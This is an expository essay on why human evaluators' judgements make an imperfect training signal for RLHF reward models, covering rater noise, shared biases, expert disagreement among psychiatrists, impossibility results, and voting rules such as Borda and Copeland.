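Evaluators can see everything that matters about an answer and still judge it badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in judgement, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often pick a good plan without comparing it with any other. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree on two conditions for trusting experienced people's intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced nurse can sense that a newborn is developing an infection before blood tests show it, because there are early signs and the nurse soon finds out which babies were ill. A stock trader lacks reliable cues because the price already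 reflects any public ones.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked, which seemed to confirm his intuitions. Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually uneven. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud poorly, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends.

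Programmers who rate code have usually written and run a lot of it, and when a program crashes, they find out quickly and unmistakably. Their judgement of whether a function works therefore deserves considerable trust, although running the function is better still. But the same programmers may never have learned which of their past programs had security holes, so their judgement of whether code is secure has had much less training.

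Advice about a career or a quarrel is harder to rate. People's lives are regular enough for some advice to be better than other advice, but luck and circumstance make its effects hard to see, and a paid rater never hears how things turned out. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues would give the rater plenty of feedback on predicting their ratings but none on whether the advice helps. Hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues proposed for training chatbots, could also train the evaluators.

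The third task is to judge an argument that a new AI system is safe to release. The overall verdict meets neither condition. There are few past cases to learn from, the systems keep changing, and serious accidents are rare. If nothing goes wrong, the evaluator can't tell whether the argument was sound or the outcome was luck. An evaluator may still be good at checking single steps, such as whether a test measured what the argument needs.

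An evaluator's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on the consistency of the evidence rather than its quality. In the *Label Over Logic?* (2026) experiments, people judging short arguments were about equally confident whether or not the argument contained a fallacy. The two conditions apply to intuitive judgement, but someone with enough time can check a proof or look up a drug interaction without any special intuition.

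### Why noise matters less than bias

Suppose each evaluator picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, one label supplies

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

of information, a little over a quarter of what a perfect evaluator would supply. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by four, so a lead of three votes makes the odds 64 to 1. The majority of 11 evaluators is right about 98.8% of the time.

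Now suppose that in one out of ten comparisons, the worse answer's confident tone misleads evaluators, so each picks it 80% of the time.

| | One evaluator | Majority of 11 | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| Share of the errors that come from the misleading tenth | 31% | 90% | 100% |

Extra evaluators remove almost all the errors except those that the confident tone causes, but they also make the remaining wrong judgements look almost certainly correct. If evaluators vote nine to two for the worse answer, a learner that assumes their mistakes are independent will calculate odds of 16,384 to 1 that this answer is better. Because these errors have a common cause, a reward model can also learn the pattern and apply it to answers that nobody has rated.

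A model fitted to noisy judgements can be more accurate than the judges who made them. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula applies the same weights every time. A reward model may improve on its evaluators in the same way. But if a clinician gives too much weight to one score, the formula will too.

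Random labelling errors still shrink the gaps between the scores a reward model learns, and large gaps shrink the most. If chance reverses 30% of the labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn a gap of about 0.4 where the correct gap is 1, and about 0.8 where it is 3. The better answer still scores higher, but the scores have less influence relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

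Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing labels at random in a public preference dataset. Reversing 16% of them halved the average gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers when the model had 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, halving the gap took 33%. Developers could easily miss the damage, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Wu also trained a reward model with half the labels reversed, which left no information in them, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model scored its picks higher when it had more answers to choose from, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated those picks no better than random ones.

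Neural networks can also memorise noise in their training labels. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, trained networks on small tables of data with 40% label noise. The networks increasingly fitted the false labels along with the true ones, and those that memorised more did worse on new cases. These networks were much smaller than language models and did a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

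### How often evaluators contradict themselves and each other

The simplest test of noise is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT requests. One reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

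| First judgement | Same reply preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 74% (34 of 46) |
| "Slightly better" | 59% (17 of 29) |
| All | 68% (51 of 75) |

Someone who has a fixed preference and follows it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The evaluators in the worked example are therefore about as consistent as these participants, though with so few repeats the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The errors also concentrate in close calls, where Wu found they do the most harm. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly everything the reward model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

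Numerical ratings show similar lapses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. On a 100-point scale, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many such ratings express no preference, because people who must give a number will give one even without an opinion. In other cases, they suggest, people do care but form a view on the spot from whatever aspect they happen to notice.

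Averaging across raters may not cancel out these lapses, because people who contradicted themselves more also rated potentially harmful requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly every request at 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

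How often people agree depends heavily on the question. In a check for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who judged whether a response broke a specific rule agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. When Wu asked 50 people which of two chatbot answers was better overall, they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed at a similarly low rate before they discussed the proposals. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in what people value rather than mistakes.

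Averaged judgements are far more stable than single ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would mean that the halves always matched. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' labels agreed better with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders, by 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both results are consistent with averaging removing noise. But a bias that everyone shares would remain in both halves of the data, and models might share it too.

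### Fluency, fatigue and invented reasons

Fluent writing is one likely source of shared bias. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer of a chatbot's errors as its answers became more plausible and better written. This is worse than missing errors at the same rate in all answers, because it favours the wrong answers that sound most convincing.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) say that a realistic model of evaluators should include, among other things, changes in energy and motivation, but they offer no measurements. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that people will label at random to save effort if nobody checks their work. Tired or careless evaluators add only noise if they click at random, but they add bias if they save effort by choosing whichever answer looks more polished.

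Asking evaluators for their reasons does not reliably expose their mistakes. After some of the choices in Wu's experiment, participants had to justify their pick on a page that showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then called the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, "specific and accurate". The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so the result may reflect poor memory or trust in the website more than arbitrary choices. It is stronger evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, since many people will evidently defend a choice they did not make. Developers who collect reasons should ask for them while both answers are in view.

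### When evaluators consult a model

Evaluators increasingly see an AI model's opinion while they judge. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled text on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. People adopted many of the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade a model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale.

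Showing evaluators a model's suggestions can make each evaluator more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose 11 evaluators are each right 80% of the time without suggestions, their errors are independent, and the model is right 85% of the time. If they all adopt its suggestions, each evaluator's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98.8% to 85% because everyone now makes the same mistakes. The new labels would still look better than the old ones on checks for agreement. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting each evaluator's own judgement before showing the suggestion, and keeping both.

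### What weighting evaluators by reliability recovers

If some evaluators are better than others, a developer can give their votes more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this without knowing any of the right answers. Their method uses the votes to guess the true preference in each comparison, then estimates how often each evaluator casts each possible vote, depending on which preference is true. It uses these estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

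Suppose the method has found that two evaluators are right 90% of the time and three others 60% of the time. The two more accurate evaluators choose answer A, and the other three choose B. A simple majority vote would select B. The weighted odds in favour of A are 9² / 1.5³, or 24 to 1, so the method selects A.

The method also reduces the influence of disputed comparisons on the final training. Ordinary methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote. This method gives a comparison half the maximum weight when reliable evaluators split evenly on it. Huang and colleagues report that adding the method to standard ones improves performance on alignment benchmarks.

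This corrects for noise and individual quirks but not for shared bias, because the method rates evaluators by how well they fit the pattern of everyone's votes. If three of the five evaluators are swayed by a confident tone, they will agree with one another, and the method will tend to rate them as reliable and discount the two who checked the facts. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical device for combining votes rather than an objectively correct answer.

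### Behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

Could a system work out by itself how people err, by studying enough of their behaviour? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns wants into behaviour, with all the person's skills and biases. The system knows the behaviour π perfectly and looks for a pair that produces it:

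p(R) = π.

Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that fits the person's behaviour, because some planner ignores R and produces the policy π regardless. An evaluator who picks the warm, wrong answer about ibuprofen may want accurate advice and mistake warmth for accuracy, or may want reassurance and choose correctly. More data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the system knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the person doesn't settle it either, because the answer is more behaviour the system has to interpret.

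Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever they want.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
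- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

If a pair (p, R) fits π, applying p to R produces π. The pair therefore contains a description of π and cannot be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair takes only a few lines of code to build from π, so its complexity is close to the minimum.

Reversing a sensible explanation gives another one that fits. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

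(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Someone who wants accurate answers and picks them 80% of the time behaves the same way as someone who wants inaccurate answers and fails to pick them 80% of the time. The second explanation is almost exactly as simple as the first, and a system that adopted it would work directly against the person.

These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of human wants and errors is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue, for example, that it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do not prove this conjecture, but the problem of the reversed pair exists even if it is false.

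The theorem is consistent with the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues, which fixes the planner in advance by assuming a Boltzmann-rational evaluator with a known β.

### How much an assumption about error can buy

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not derive from behaviour alone. A few modest assumptions of this kind might let a system infer the rest from data.

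The weak assumption that evaluators are right more often than they are wrong is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. A developer can also measure evaluators' errors on questions with known answers, then assume that evaluators make similar errors on similar questions. Both assumptions are reasonable for most comparisons, but the first fails in cases like the misleading tenth, where most evaluators are wrong. The second fails when the questions developers can check are easier than the ones they can't.

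A learner with an accurate model of people's errors can learn more from someone who makes them than from someone who doesn't. If the learner knows to reverse the answers, an evaluator who is wrong 80% of the time supplies the same 0.28 bits as one who is right 80% of the time. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from driving. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whatever speed they prefer, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their behaviour reveals which they prefer.

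Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, in small random environments. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality let a learner that modelled the person correctly infer their goals better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

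In the simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes left the learner further from the truth than ignoring the person's behaviour. Suppose five evaluators judge one of the misleading comparisons, and four pick the worse answer. A learner that models each evaluator as right 80% of the time assigns a 98.5% probability to the worse answer being better. A learner that correctly models the bias assigns 98.5% to the truth, and one that ignores the labels stays at 50%.

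A learner's model of human error does not have to be exact. Learners that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than those that assumed noise. But the researchers chose the bias in each simulation, whereas real people have many biases at once, some of them unknown. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because checking inferences about real people's goals already requires assumptions about how those people err. Lindner and El-Assady note that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results, and argue that any realistic model would have to vary by person and context and change over time.

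### A bias confined to rare contexts

Two theoretical papers from 2025 propose limits on what human feedback can achieve. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a bias that affects only a small share α of contexts, such as questions about one unusual illness. The learner has to decide between two possible worlds that differ only in which action is better in those contexts. Choosing the wrong world costs γ on average. In the proof, the labels in the rare contexts lean towards one action in the first world and towards the other in the second, each time with probability 1/2 + ε. After n queries, the learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

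(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

Suppose the bias affects 1% of contexts and the labels lean 60 to 40, so that ε is 0.1. The guaranteed minimum loss is about 11% of γ after 1,000 queries, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. This minimum shrinks exponentially as data accumulates, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". The actual loss need not shrink with it, but Gaikwad also shows that it can. If something flags the rare contexts, about 230 labels from them are enough to bring the expected loss below 1% of γ. The learner would have to look through about 23,000 contexts to find that many.

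The proof relies on labels that differ between the two worlds, so its rare contexts are merely noisy and short of data. Gaikwad's written definition seems to describe something harsher, in which labels favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. For example, action A might be better in the first world and B in the second, while evaluators choose A 60% of the time in both. The labels would then have the same distribution in both worlds, and the learner could not work out which world it is in from any number of them. This is the same problem as the reversed explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A gap of this kind would persist, and flagging the contexts would not close it unless the developer also knew that evaluators tend to be wrong there.

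The model also assumes that labels in all the other contexts are purely random. In practice, ordinary comparisons contain a lot of information, some of which may help in the rare contexts if people's values and errors are similar there.

### Feedback as a channel of limited capacity

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the evaluator as a communication channel. What the person wants passes first into a judgement and then into feedback, and each stage can transmit only so much information. Suppose the person has one of M equally likely wishes, each of which calls for a different response, and the feedback carries at most C bits. In the simplest case, where a response is either right or wrong, the error rate is at least

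1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

or zero if this is negative. With a thousand possible wishes and the 0.28 bits of a single label from an evaluator who is right 80% of the time, the system must fail at least 87% of the time.

Cao emphasises that more training data cannot lower this floor, which is true in the model because the system receives only one message about each wish. It can learn from a million earlier cases how people express themselves, but the message about the present wish still contains at most C bits. If the system can collect several labels about the same wish, their information adds up. Thirty-six independent labels could carry about ten bits, which is enough in principle to pick out one wish in a thousand and remove the floor.

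The bound therefore applies best to a passing wish expressed once. It is much weaker for values that stay the same over thousands of comparisons, which are what developers usually hope to learn through RLHF. It can be loose even for passing wishes. In the earlier case of four wishes and a single thumbs up or down, the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero, although the true minimum is one half. Cao also suggests that once feedback has used up the channel's capacity, further training fits the evaluators' habits instead of their values, which would help to explain sycophancy. This is plausible, but the bound does not imply it. If evaluators shared a taste for flattery, that would produce sycophancy however much information each label carried.

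## When competent evaluators disagree

Two competent evaluators can read the same answer carefully and still score it differently. Standard RLHF treats the difference as error. That is reasonable if one of them missed something, but not if they disagree about what makes an answer good. Mental health is a demanding test case because trained experts can do the rating and mistakes can be fatal. There is also little to check a rating against, since, as one psychiatrist in a recent study noted, no blood test can identify a good response.

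### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 answers each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described each score. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

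The table shows each psychiatrist's average score and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. A 5 is always the best score, so a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
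|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

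Disagreement was high on some of the most dangerous topics. The mean absolute deviation of the scores was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Answers about hallucinations were as disputed as those about suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and did not mark down a safe answer for missing a chance to engage. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so C gave 92% of all answers a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied with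 an answer's boundaries if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

When psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as having a partial disclaimer and being mildly over-directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged the answer.

### What three raters can establish

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and it convincingly shows that three experts with a shared rubric and a practice session can disagree so much that their average score is a doubtful target for training. But a sample of three can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Because only one person held each outlook, the study also can't separate the outlook from that person's temperament or their views on whether chatbots belong in mental health care. The confidence interval for the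 overall ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because there were thousands of ratings, but another three psychiatrists might agree much more or much less.

Part of the disagreement is a difference in strictness. If A gives two answers 5 and 4, and C gives them 3 and 2, this version of the ICC counts the gap as disagreement, although both would choose the same answer in a comparison. The low figures are therefore a bigger problem for reward models that learn from ratings than for those that learn from comparisons. Comparisons would not have helped much on boundaries, though, because C gave almost every answer the same score.

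The evidence that each psychiatrist applied a coherent outlook is mixed. C's scores for boundaries fit what C said in the interview. But Jafari and colleagues describe C as seeing the most harm in the answers, even though C's high scores on the two harm factors mean the least harm under their rubric. People's explanations of their past choices are also weak evidence, since most participants in Wu's experiment failed to object when asked to justify choices they hadn't made. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement was noise.

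### Separating values from everything else

A better rubric would remove some of this disagreement. On the boundaries scale, a 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 is for an answer that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Using a separate scale for each might bring their scores closer together, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should remind people that it is an AI.

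That question is partly factual. Reminders might stop people from relying on the chatbot too much, or they might drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to. If the psychiatrists disagree about how often each happens, records of what users did next could bring them closer. They disagree about values if they accept the same forecast but weigh the two harms differently. Good forecasts are scarce here. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Their conclusion that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement goes further than their evidence.

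Disagreement in ordinary preference data also has mixed causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clear disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They then examined a sample from each by hand and often found several causes for the same disagreement. Evaluators differed over how long an answer should be in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases. The request was open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. A clarifying question would settle many of the ambiguous requests, and more careful checking would catch many of the errors, but differences over length would remain. It is hard to tell the cause from the votes alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that in its own data on offensive posts, a two-to-one split among three evaluators may only mean that one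 of them misread the text.

A study could separate the causes by testing them one at a time:

- Ask each evaluator to score some answers twice. If people differ from one another no more than they differ from themselves, noise is enough to explain it.
- Rewrite the ambiguous parts of the rubric, or supply missing facts such as the user's age, and see whether disagreement falls on fresh answers.
- Ask for forecasts and value judgements separately. How likely is this user to seek help after reading the answer, and how bad would it be if they didn't?
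- Ask evaluators to score some answers by a colleague's standard. If C can reproduce A's scores, they understand each other and disagree about which standard to use.

Researchers would need several evaluators with each professional outlook before they could attribute the remaining differences to outlook. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they start rating, which would also mean researchers don't have to rely on explanations the experts give afterwards.

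### What a single reward model does with a split

Suppose only a disagreement about values remains. For 60% of people, answer A has a utility of 1 and answer B a utility of 0. For the other 40%, B has a utility of 10 and A a utility of 0. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer, so there is no noise. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these choices best when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

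Suppose 60% of evaluators weakly prefer response A, which gives them a utility of 1, and 40% strongly prefer response B, which gives them a utility of 10. Each group gets 0 from the other response. A reward model trained on their choices scores A higher, although the average utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. More data would not help, because everyone would make the same choices if the majority had the strong preference and the minority the weak one.

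Calling B the better answer does assume that the strength of different people's preferences can be measured on one scale. Someone who rejects that assumption may be content to let the majority decide. But reinforcement learning makes the majority larger in the policy's answers than it was among evaluators. If 60% of evaluators prefer A, the starting policy gives A and B equally often, and the drift penalty λ is 0.1, the best policy gives A about 58 times as often as B (1.5 to the power of 10), or about 98% of the time. Real reward models also fail to reflect such splits. The ones that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as firmly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every evaluator's label.

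Oddly, mistakes would help, as they do with a single evaluator. If the same people chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, because they care little, while the minority would almost always pick B. A would win 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would favour B by about 0.25. Mistakes give little information about how strong a very strong preference is, though, since someone with a gap of 5 chooses consistently more than 99% of the time.

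### A voting rule that nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the few who need them.

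Standard preference learning provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, changing one option's score cannot reduce the loss, so each option's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their real win rates.

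The Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins under majority rule because most evaluators rank it first. But if the Borda count gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B wins with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
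|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. A would have come first if only A and B had been compared, so adding an answer that nobody likes best changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can also affect the scores, which matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This looks like routine data cleaning, but it puts A first again, because the reward model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule).

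Evaluators who understand the rule can exploit it. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks options by average utility when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every option. Some noise fits that condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because one group cares about one topic far more than everyone else does. They prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also note that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be good, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

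### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same β. If people choose a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

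In that case, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ≈ 2.34

when there are many options. To see why, suppose 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Each answer wins about half the comparisons, but the average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.08 for B. If there were many answers like B, a method that saw only the comparisons could do no better than guess which one was A.

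Without a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this figure, about 5.5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the policy cannot give often without drifting too far. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C, so a tiny group that loves B can put it ahead of A, even if A is far better on average. This example only works if the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting policy usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting policy, which is closer to ordinary practice.

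Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.34 even with a drift limit. It looks for a policy without using scores, choosing one whose answers would win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any permitted rival. This protects against the worst cases but does not detect strong preferences that the comparisons don't reveal. In the noiseless example, it would still choose A over B.

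If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is evenly and bitterly split. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart under mild conditions, because they show which preferences go together. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Modelling the spread of opinion

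Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden difference in instructions.

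The range can also make the reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, preferred it 13% of the time. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

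A wide range of ratings shows where people disagree, but not why or whose view should prevail. Careless ratings can therefore look like a clash of values. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is itself a choice to avoid whatever some people strongly dislike. That makes sense for instructions on building weapons, but it could also remove information about Pell Grants. Jafari and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal to act conservatively or bring in a human, which at least avoids hiding the dispute in an average.

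A simpler option is to train on every rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven small models to be less toxic. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. They take this as evidence that disagreement is useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also discards the disagreement, reduced toxicity by 0.229, which was not reliably different from the result of keeping them all. The toxicity scores came from a language model applying a single standard, so the experiment cannot show that the trained models served people with different standards better.

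### Separate models for groups and individuals

If the system can identify the user, it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. In the noiseless example, giving each person the answer they prefer yields an average utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, which is more than giving everyone either answer would yield.

Some developers train a reward model for each group. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. But members of the same group often disagreed. On toxicity, their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A group's model can therefore fail to reflect the views of a minority within the group, just as a single model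 does in the whole population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) raises the related objection that, in a system combining models of different communities, it is hard to test whether each model represents its community well.

Personal reward models avoid crude groupings. No single person gives enough feedback to train a whole model, so the method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few shared reward functions from everyone and a set of weights for each person. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a few choices may be enough to estimate how much a user cares about each. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

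Personalisation also cannot settle disputes about what is good for someone. The three psychiatrists disagreed about how a chatbot should treat a person in crisis, and knowing which answers that person prefers does not resolve the disagreement. Personalisation does not help either when an answer affects other people.

### Written rules, deliberation and the choice of evaluators

Developers can also settle a question by setting a rule before anyone rates an answer. A rule that the chatbot must always say it is an AI would have removed most of the dispute over boundaries. The EUDAIMONIA check and Wu's experiment suggest that people agree more often on whether an answer breaks a specific rule than on which of two answers is better.

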